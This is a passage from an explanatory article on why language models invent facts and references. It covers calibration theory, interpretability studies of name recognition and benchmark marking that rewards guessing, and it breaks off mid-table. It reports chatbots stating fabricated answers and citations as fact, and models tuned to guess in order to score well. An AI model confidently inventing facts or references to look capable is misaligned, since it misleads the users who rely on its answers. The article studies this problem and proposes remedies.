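The cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, which is slightly less, so every date is classified as false. Half of the test examples are true, so the misclassification rate is one half. The formula gives 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.7 per cent. A model that picks dates at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7 per cent.

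The formula holds because each kind of wrong verdict corresponds to errors when the same model writes. A falsehood judged "true" has a probability above the cut-off, so the model will write it more often than if it spread its output evenly over all the falsehoods. A truth judged "false" has too little probability. Since all the probabilities add up to 100 per cent, the missing probability must go to other statements. Other truths below the cut-off can receive very little of it, and the term |V|/|E| allows for that. Truths above the cut-off could receive more, but the model would then give them too much probability, and δ allows for that. The rest goes to falsehoods. The 2 is there because each kind of statement makes up half of the test.

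Calibration is the match between how sure a model is and how often it is right. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days for which she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. δ is a looser check that compares the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off with the share of real text that does.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. Suppose 60 per cent of a model's output lay above the cut-off, but only 50 per cent of real text did. Scaling down all those probabilities together would improve the model's predictions, and pretraining keeps making such improvements until few remain. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 fit this account. The model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it less well afterwards. Kalai and Vempala caution that calibration on a multiple-choice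 test differs from calibration in free writing, the subject of their theory.

### Facts that the training text states once

The formula doesn't show how many facts a model is missing. Those facts can't be counted directly, but the mathematician Alan Turing devised a way to estimate their share by counting the things that occur exactly once. I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. A hundred well-known people have eight statements each, and another 200 people have one each. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20 per cent chance (200 in 1,000) that it was the only one for that person, in which case the birthday can't be worked out from the other 999. The removed statement is a fair stand-in for the next one the model will be given, so roughly 20 per cent of new birthday statements will concern people whose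 birthdays aren't in the training text.

The calculation divides by the 1,000 statements, not the 300 people, because it assumes that users also ask more often about well-known people. If users ask a base model for 1,000 birthdays in the same proportions, about 200 of the questions will be about people for whom it has no date. Ordinary text seldom contains sentences like "I don't know her birthday", so a calibrated base model seldom replies that way. Instead it guesses about 200 dates, at most one of which will be right by luck, so about 199 of its 1,000 answers are false.

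In the example, the model remembers the birthdays of all 200 people who appear once. Those people are used only to estimate how many others are missing. The proof relies on the fact that a missing birthday cannot have influenced the model. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* illustrates this by supposing that the missing answers are drawn by lot after training has finished. The model would be exactly the same, so it can do no better than chance on those answers.

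Kalai and colleagues prove a minimum below 20 per cent, because they leave a margin for an unrepresentative sample. With 1,000 statements, the margin is so wide that the theorem guarantees nothing. With a million statements in the same proportions, a perfectly calibrated model must give at least about 8 per cent false answers, and with a billion, at least about 19 per cent. The small example illustrates the arithmetic, but the theorem gives a useful minimum only for very large bodies of text, which is what developers use.

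In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the rule by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They trained very simple language models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A false record might pair a real film with the wrong director. As the share of records that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false records in the models' output rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The false share rose no higher because the models also became worse calibrated, and the formula subtracts miscalibration.

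They also made calibration worse on purpose. They trained a small modern model on made-up biographies, about 28 per cent of which appeared once, and late in training showed it 5 per cent of the biographies ten times. False statements fell by roughly 40 per cent, since the model became more likely to reproduce the repeated material. But in two versions of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, late repetition increased false statements, while early repetition reduced them by 8 to 10 per cent. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to a commercial chatbot, but the experiments support the link between rare facts, calibration and falsehood.

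### From birthdays to references

A reference contains several arbitrary facts. Someone who knows only that an article is about homework and sleep cannot work out who wrote it, which journal accepted it or what page it starts on. A few parts of a reference follow rules, and a model can get those right while getting the arbitrary facts wrong.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) includes an example from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published "Generative adversarial networks" in the journal *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, in volume 63. GPT-4.1 listed the correct authors and journal, but altered the title, dated the article 2023 and put it in volume 66. The journal publishes one volume a year, so volume 66 is the right one for 2023. The model followed the journal's numbering pattern but got the article's year and volume wrong. The invented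 ruling "Varghese" also had a volume number that was right for its year.

Kalai and Vempala, who first applied the rule about facts seen once to language models, concluded that it doesn't explain invented references. Authors want readers to find their work, so even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, on a university web page and in several indexes. Very few references occur only once in the training text, apart from those to brand-new publications. On this reasoning, the share of references missing from the training text is small, and pretraining doesn't force a model to invent titles.

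They suggest that the cause may be limited capacity. A model may have far more parameters than there are articles in the world, but those parameters also have to hold grammar, geography, recipes and everything else. The later formula from Kalai and colleagues covers this case because it applies whatever the reason a model misjudges statements. They demonstrate this with an old type of language model that predicted each word from only the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If half of the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time, however many sentences it has trained on. Similarly, a model that has processed a reference forty times without retaining it is in the same position as one that has never processed it.

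The general formula, then, explains invented references better than the birthday rule does. But it is less informative, because it can't predict how many references a given model will have failed to retain, which only experiments can show.

### Why famous works fare better

Kalai and colleagues remark that large language models seldom get Albert Einstein's birthday or the title of his dissertation wrong. This is because those facts are repeated so often in their training data. Niimi measured the effect of repetition for research papers. He asked GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 computing topics, told it to leave blank any detail it was unsure of, and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but contained an error, such as the wrong journal or co-author, and 17 matched no real paper. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found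 invention rates between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent across ten models.

Niimi then compared accuracy with each paper's citation count, a rough measure of how often the paper appears in training text. The more citations a paper had, the closer GPT-4.1 came to its true details. At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from composing references to reproducing them. From about 1,250 citations, it tended to reproduce them almost word for word.

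The upper figure describes only a tendency. A 2020 paper on retrieval had 12,218 citations, yet GPT-4.1 gave it the wrong year and publication. The Goodfellow article had 19,612 citations, and Niimi thinks the model merged it with other works because Goodfellow had published a paper with almost the same title in 2014 and several surveys use similar wording. The sample was also small and came from one model and one field.

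Within a reference, the parts that people repeat most often were the most reliable. Titles and first authors improved at lower citation counts, since they also appear in blog posts and discussions. Co-authors and journal names improved only at about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers, which rarely appear outside reference lists, remained unreliable even for well-known papers. The accuracy of the year was unrelated to the number of citations. Niimi's explanation is that the model usually supplies a year when researchers were busy with the topic, without having memorized the particular paper.

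Other studies rank the parts somewhat differently. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) collected about 12,000 references from each model it tested and found that authors were the least accurate part for every model. The survey of earlier work in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) also ranks titles as the most accurate part, but ranks the DOI, an article's permanent identification code, last. The first study's result for authors is compatible with Niimi's if a model often gets the first name in a list right and makes up the others.

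Models should be especially prone to errors about recent publications, because few people have had time to mention them. Consistent with this, *GhostCite* (2026) found that 27.61 per cent of the references dated 2000 were invented, compared with 98.75 per cent of those dated 2025. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, though, because an invented article has only the date the model gave it. A model that tended to put recent years on its inventions would produce the same pattern. *GhostCite* also found that the references that recurred often were to well-known papers, and that real references varied less than invented ones between attempts.

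### Whether invention is inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* makes its claim only about calibrated models, and Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate. It answers a fixed list of questions, including one about the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and replies "I don't know" to anything else.

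Such a program is consistent with the formula. It abstains far more often than ordinary text does, so it imitates that text poorly and its δ is large. Post-training can move a chatbot some way in the same direction by making it less faithful to the training text and more willing to abstain. A chatbot can also look facts up. Kalai and Vempala's analysis supports doing so even if the database contains only the training text, because a database keeps the page numbers that a model loses.

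*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much stronger claim that no design, training method or wording of the question can eliminate hallucination from a language model. The proof uses a technique that the mathematician Georg Cantor devised in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Imagine a table with a row for every language model that a computer could list, including all existing ones, and a column for every possible question. Each cell holds one model's answer to one question. We can define the correct answers by going down the diagonal, making the correct answer to question 1 different from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 different from model 2's, and so on. Every model in the table is then wrong at least once. A variation on this method makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions.

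The mathematics is sound, but the proof defines the correct answers to contradict the models, unlike an ordinary fact such as Kalai's birthday. It shows that for any set of models there is some imaginable set of truths on which they fail. Xu and colleagues reason that their formal world is part of the real one, so the result must apply to real models too. That step is weak for ordinary facts but stronger for some problems in mathematics and logic, where they can name real tasks that no program can complete in a reasonable time, or at all.

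The proof also counts any departure from the single correct answer as a hallucination, which is far broader than a plausible falsehood presented as fact. By this definition, a program that ran out of time while writing out a very long list would be hallucinating. Xu and colleagues accept that a model can decline any number of questions, or all of them, without hallucinating. But once it answers a question outside its training data, that answer is wrong in some imaginable world.

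The proof also doesn't show how often errors occur. A model could get infinitely many questions wrong and those could still be a vanishingly small share of all questions, just as there are infinitely many powers of ten but they become extremely rare among the whole numbers. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) takes this position in its title. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) defends inevitability from a different premise, that a model has to deal with an open world.

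The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Xu and colleagues write that their main theorem does not apply to a model with access to outside knowledge, such as a search engine or a database, though they leave open how well that remedy works on a large scale. They also acknowledge that their proof does not account for hallucinations on problems within a model's computing ability. Invented references belong in that category, because a computer can easily find an article's page numbers in an index. Probably no system can answer every conceivable question without error, but that doesn't explain why ChatGPT made up "Varghese", and a chatbot can still reply that it can't find a case.

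## How one model decides whether it recognises a name

The same chatbot may say that it knows nothing about one person and invent a fact about another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025), a study by Anthropic, examines the calculations behind this difference in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. The study found that the model declines to answer by default and answers when it recognises the name in the question. One of the study's examples is a false citation.

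### Features, and how researchers alter them

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Units called neurons compute these numbers. A single neuron usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so watching one reveals little. Lindsey and colleagues therefore built a replacement model that approximates the original's calculations using 30 million units called features, which are more specialised than neurons. Most features are inactive most of the time, and many respond to one recognisable idea. The researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it. If those passages are all about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature.

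They then trace which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to an answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin".

The trace comes from the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by changing numbers inside the original model as it runs. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" ones, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

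### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Lindsey and colleagues tested the model with the name Michael Batkin, which it did not know. When it was continuing a text, as a base model does, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

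In the trace of the second reply, features related to sport pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. The user-assistant conversation format activates these "can't answer" features by default. "Unknown name" features, which also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears, strengthened them.

When asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features specific to Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features. Recognising a name means only that features like these are active.

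The researchers then asked about Batkin again while artificially activating the "known answer" features. The model's answer changed from an apology to a seemingly random sport. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, such interventions made it answer "quite consistently" that Batkin plays chess. When the researchers suppressed these features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

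Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

When asked to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That famous paper is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. The guess was plausible because Karpathy works in the same field, but it combined a real title and a real researcher into a false citation.

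The model did better with a less well-known researcher. When asked for a paper by Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said it could not confidently name one. None of the "known answer" features was active. When the researchers activated them, the model made up an answer for Batson too.

For Karpathy, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. They held back the "can't answer" features, and the model gave the most plausible title it could. When the researchers suppressed the recognition features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

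A model can therefore recognise a name without having the fact that a user asks for. Anthropic writes that such misfires can happen when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. In Karpathy's case, the model did have information about his field of research, which made the wrong answer more believable.

Chatbots cite famous papers more accurately than obscure ones, but a famous researcher's name often appears in the training text without any particular paper. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a similar gap for other subjects. Models knew names better than founding dates, and the difference grew with the subject's prominence. Thousands of texts may mention a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Between 37 and 47 per cent of answers to questions about years were wrong, compared with less than 1 per cent for capitals.

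A model can recognise a name with almost no knowledge behind it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Polish models of several sizes on the names of athletes. Even in the smallest model, the internal numbers differed between athletes it knew and the others. Yet by a strict standard it answered none of the 42 questions about well-known athletes correctly, while the largest model answered 19 correctly.

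A student who asks a chatbot for a paper by a leading scholar may get a wrong answer, as the person who asked about Karpathy did. Asking about an obscure scholar might get a more honest reply.

### How much the study can show

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample". Understanding the method's results takes a few hours of human work, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The study therefore shows that this mechanism can cause invented citations, but not how many it causes.

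Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model, released in October 2024, and Anthropic had trained it to admit ignorance. Models that other companies trained differently might lack the default, or might recognise names without using that information.

### Recognition in other models

Researchers had already found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2, a small model from Google. Several studies from 2026 look for similar signals in other models that anyone can download and inspect.

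*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) is the closest repeat of the Batkin experiment. Brzezinka gave twelve models from four families the names of 1,200 real Polish people and places and 240 invented ones, and read each model's internal numbers just before it began to answer. In every family, those numbers helped to separate real names from invented ones. For the largest model in each family, they did so better than the spelling of the names alone.

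Brzezinka then compared the internal numbers of Google's Gemma-4-12B for well-known athletes with those for unknown ones. The average difference gives a "direction", a fixed set of changes to those numbers that makes a name register as more familiar when added and less familiar when subtracted. When Brzezinka subtracted enough of it, the model declined to answer 100 per cent of questions about 42 well-known athletes, up from 24 per cent. Adding it cut the refusal rate for unknown and invented athletes from 73 per cent to zero, and the model wrote fluent, made-up biographies instead. Random changes of the same size produced garbled text.

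This is strong evidence that a sense of familiarity can control whether a model declines to answer, though only in one model and for one kind of name. Brzezinka altered the numbers throughout the answer, so the experiment does not prove that the model normally decides this way.

Another study found a much weaker link between recognising a name and declining to answer. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a small version of Gemma 2 about 50 invented subjects, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. A simple statistical test of the model's internal numbers separated the two groups perfectly. But when they amplified a feature that responds to unfamiliar names, by up to fifty times, the model declined no more often.

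Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar result in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Given one known and one unknown name, the best single feature identified which was which about 81 per cent of the time, but altering it did not change how often the model declined to answer. Disabling 200 features at once raised wrong answers about known subjects from 62 to 77 per cent and cut correct ones from 8 per cent to zero.

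These results suggest that models commonly register whether a name is familiar, but that only some use this information to decide whether to answer.

### Models that answer by default

Many models do not decline by default as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. When Brzezinka tested the largest model in each family, only Gemma-4-12B ever declined. The other three gave 1,600 answers each, a quarter of them about invented people and places. Gemma-4-12B declined more than half of the questions about real people but only 3 per cent of those about cities, which looks more like a general tendency to decline biographical questions than a response to missing information. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) also found a group of models that always produced a confident biography.

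Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a different order of events in ten models from five families. They used questions that had no definite answer or came with a text that didn't contain the answer. The parts of each model that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that promote declining mostly acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

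Strengthening the parts of the models that favour declining to answer reduced unjustified answers from about 30 to 20 per cent, but raised refusals of answerable questions from 32 to about 42 per cent. Few of the questions resemble a request for a fact about a named person, so the results do not contradict the account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They show that a model can contain signs that a question is unanswerable and still answer it.

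Some models decline to answer for reasons that have little to do with whether they could answer correctly. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested the very small model Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions. It declined 147, all about events after its training text ended. Nearly all the questions about such events named a year. The model never declined a question about an obscure older fact, such as who won the Oscar for best actor in 1968, although it got two-thirds of those questions wrong.

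Kazei could make most of the wrong answers open like a refusal, but only about a third of these went on to refuse. In the rest, the model still gave an answer. Kazei also looked for a feature specific to inventing and found none. In this model, an invention seems to be an ordinary attempt to answer with the fact missing.

False recognition also occurs in newer commercial models. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names. These figures describe the models' replies, so they don't show whether the internal mechanism is the same as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

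### Signals for each part of a reference

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that indicate when a model is inventing an answer. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, tested six models on trivia questions. Using fewer than one in a thousand neurons, they could tell invented answers from correct ones 70 to 84 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons already helped distinguish invented answers before post-training, which fits the theory that invention begins in pretraining.

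Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed in two small Google models that such neurons help to predict invented answers. But 19 of the 22 neurons they examined in one model closely tracked other neurons, so the method had picked a few out of many that carry similar information. Switching off the selected neurons lowered the models' share of correct answers by about one to two percentage points.

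*Where Fake Citations Are Made* applied the approach to references in Qwen2.5-32B, another Alibaba model. The researchers could detect errors in each part of a reference from the model's internal numbers, but a test trained to detect errors in one part, such as the authors, was little better than chance at detecting errors in another, such as the title. They then altered the neurons associated with errors in each part. The table shows the percentage of references in which that part was correct.

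| Part of the reference | Unaltered model | Its neurons switched off | Its neurons amplified fourfold | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Journal or conference | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons made every part of the references less accurate, so these neurons influence the errors. Switching them off improved only the titles and authors. Each test used about 100 references, so a gain of six percentage points is about six references. Even after the improvement, the model gave the wrong authors in about three out of four references.

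## Exam marking for machines: how tests reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to reply "I don't know", but many models still guess when they don't know the answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives an example from November 2025, when the researchers asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek replied "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

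Pretraining explains why models guess, but not why they still do it after years of work to stop it. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests work like a school exam that takes no marks off for wrong answers.

### One point or nothing

The standard tests, called benchmarks, usually give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30 per cent sure of its answer to each of 100 hard questions. If it is well calibrated, about 30 of those answers are right. It would score about 30 points by answering every question, but it would also state about 70 falsehoods. If it always replied "I don't know", it would state no falsehoods and score zero.

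The same holds at any level of confidence. A random guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining to answer is never the best choice under this kind of marking, because at least one possible answer always has some chance of being right. The proof also applies to a chatbot with a search engine, since guessing still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing.

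The marking also favours detail. When a question asks for a birthday, "September 30" might earn the point, but "sometime in autumn" probably won't, even though the model may have no basis for a more precise answer.

Benchmark scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. A method that makes a model admit ignorance instead of guessing wrongly also removes some lucky guesses, so the model's accuracy falls and the method looks like a failure. OpenAI's results on the SimpleQA questions show how large the effect can be. The first three rows of the table come from Kalai and colleagues, and the last two apply a penalty to the same results.

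| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| No answer | 52 | 1 |
| Score if each error costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |
| Score if each error costs 3 points | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Its lead doesn't reflect greater knowledge. In a later run, the researchers added an instruction to each question to make a best guess. The newer model then almost stopped declining to answer, and it got 21.8 per cent right against 20.2 per cent for o4-mini.

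In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues looked at how ten benchmarks from prominent public rankings treat "I don't know". Nine gave it no credit, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-bench, in which models repair software. The tenth, WildBench, scores replies to real users from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a partly invented answer.

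Researchers have published tests of hallucination for years, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that another one would help much. They contrast hallucination with the habit some chatbots had of opening replies with "Certainly". One test can be enough to correct that habit, because dropping the word barely affects a model's other scores. Admitting ignorance, however, lowers its score on most major benchmarks.

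The argument about incentives is convincing, but the evidence that benchmarks cause hallucination in finished chatbots is indirect. Kalai and colleagues show that the usual marking favours models that guess, but they did not train the same model under two marking schemes and compare the results.

### Subtracting points for errors

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The examiner picks a confidence threshold, t, above which a guess should score better on average than "I don't know". A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points.

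For a threshold of 75 per cent, t is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75 divided by 0.25, which is 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints this as 2.) A model with exactly 75 per cent confidence gains 1 point on three answers out of four and loses 3 points on the other, so on average it gains nothing by answering. If its confidence is higher, answering raises its score on average. The table shows the average gain or loss from answering one question.

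| How sure the model is | No penalty | Error costs 1 (t = 0.5) | Error costs 3 (t = 0.75) | Error costs 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +0.5 |

At the 75 per cent threshold, the model that was 30 per cent sure now loses 1.8 points per guess on average, or about 180 points over 100 questions. Giving three-quarters of a point for "I don't know" and nothing for an error would create the same incentive.

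Some exams for people have long penalised wrong answers. India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine subtract marks for them, and the American SAT used to. The instructions state the penalty, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. Earlier researchers also penalised language models for errors, but mostly without stating the penalty in the model's instructions.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because some errors do more harm than others. Misstating what an abbreviation stands for is a nuisance, but misstating how many people a lift can carry is dangerous. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model does best depends on the examiner. Stating it lets the same model guess in a pub quiz and hold back in a legal brief.

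However, stating a penalty did not make existing models cautious enough. In February 2026 the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with thresholds of 0, 50, 75 and 90 per cent. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at the two highest thresholds all four scored below zero. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. The models had overestimated their chances of being right, and rewording the question did not correct that.

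### A benchmark that penalises guessing

In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, published *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that subtracts points for errors. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields including law, health, business and software. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them out on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. One question requires models to give the energy content of coal coke in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

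The models get no search engine and no documents. Their instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, although they do not state a penalty. Two of the published measures are easy to confuse:

- The net score is the percentage of questions the model got right minus the percentage it got wrong. It runs from −100 to 100. An error costs 1 point, so guessing pays above 50 per cent confidence.
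- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all the answers that were not correct, which include partly correct answers and refusals.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero at the benchmark's launch, and that all the others were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. A program that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth. The new Gemini 3 Pro soon took the lead with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

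Scores rose quickly in 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a net score of 40 in June, mainly because it got more questions right. In October the company dropped questions that had become too easy from version 1.1 of the test, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, in early December Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and 79 per cent of its answers right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rates, about 4 per cent.

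### Why the hallucination rate misleads

Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be worked out from its other two results. It got 79 questions in 100 right and its net score was 67, so it must have got about 12 wrong. Dividing those 12 by the 21 it did not get right gives a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51 to 63 per cent.

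The table compares Fable 5.2 with three models from the launch. The wrong-answer counts and the two negative net scores are calculated in the same way from the published figures.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | −6 |
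| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 67 |

Choosing by hallucination rate alone would favor Claude 4.5 Haiku over Fable 5.2, even though Haiku gave nearly twice as many wrong answers and about a fifth as many right ones, on questions that were, if anything, easier. The rate excludes every question a model gets right. That left 84 questions for Haiku but only 21 for Fable 5.2, presumably the hardest, so a few wrong guesses raised Fable 5.2's rate sharply.

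Ignoring the few partly correct answers, 12 of Fable 5.2's roughly 91 answers were wrong, or 13 per cent. That figure is better for newspaper readers than a "57 per cent hallucination rate", which they may well take to mean that more than half of what the chatbot writes is false.

A low rate can mislead too, because a model can get close to zero by declining nearly every question. The third-lowest rate in the December table, 8 per cent, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. In an earlier table from Artificial Analysis, the lowest was 1 per cent, for another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. Kalai and colleagues point out that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. If it has learned no Māori, it can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to judge whether it can answer each one.

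The 4 per cent figure still means that the two Gemini models gave at most about 4 wrong answers in 100, a third of Fable 5.2's total. They also got fewer right. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. If the test deducted 9 points for each error instead of 1, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about −29, while a cautious model with only 30 right answers and 3 wrong ones would score 3. Fable 5.2 might decline more often, though, if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

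These figures don't measure everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that leading models found hard. People mostly ask easier ones, often with web search switched on. An error on the benchmark also isn't necessarily an invention. Under the grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong if the correct software version number is "1.5.0".

The benchmark also barely tests whether models get references right. Jackson and colleagues deliberately avoided questions about publishing details and page numbers, except in fields such as law where experts need to know particular sections. A model could therefore do very well on AA-Omniscience and still invent the volume number of a journal article.

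### Training models to decline

The difference between Google's model generations suggests that developers can change how readily a model guesses. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro got 54 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions right but had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent, meaning that when it lacked the correct answer, it gave a wrong one 88 per cent of the time. About a year later, two Gemini 4 models had rates of only about 4 per cent. The questions had changed somewhat, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

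Reinforcement learning can train a model to decline by using the marking scheme as the reward. Suppose the model gets 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining and −3 for an error. On questions it would get right less than three-quarters of the time, declining gives a higher average reward, so training makes the model more likely to decline. The model needs some internal sign of which questions those are, and the experiments on familiar names suggest that many models have one. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Damani and colleagues, *Beyond Binary Rewards*, on training models to reason about their own uncertainty.

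Kalai and colleagues also mention a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which simple additional training on new information reduced hallucination at first but later increased it.

Developers don't always make new models more cautious. Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than its predecessor, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent because it answered more often when it was uncertain (The Decoder, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*). Artificial Analysis (2026) found a similar pattern in September. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4 per cent of the questions and got 67.2 per cent right, up from 65.4 per cent for Fable 5, while its hallucination rate rose from 63.6 to 72.6 per cent. For every 100 questions, it gave roughly two more right answers and two more wrong ones. The net score stayed level because each error cancels one right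 answer. If each error cancelled three, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5.

### What caution costs

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* measures what models lose by being cautious, using a method that requires no new training. The model answers each question twice, independently, then compares the answers. It gives the first if they agree and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows how this changed the four models' results on SimpleQA when the question mentioned no penalty. The numbers of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

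| Per 100 questions | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
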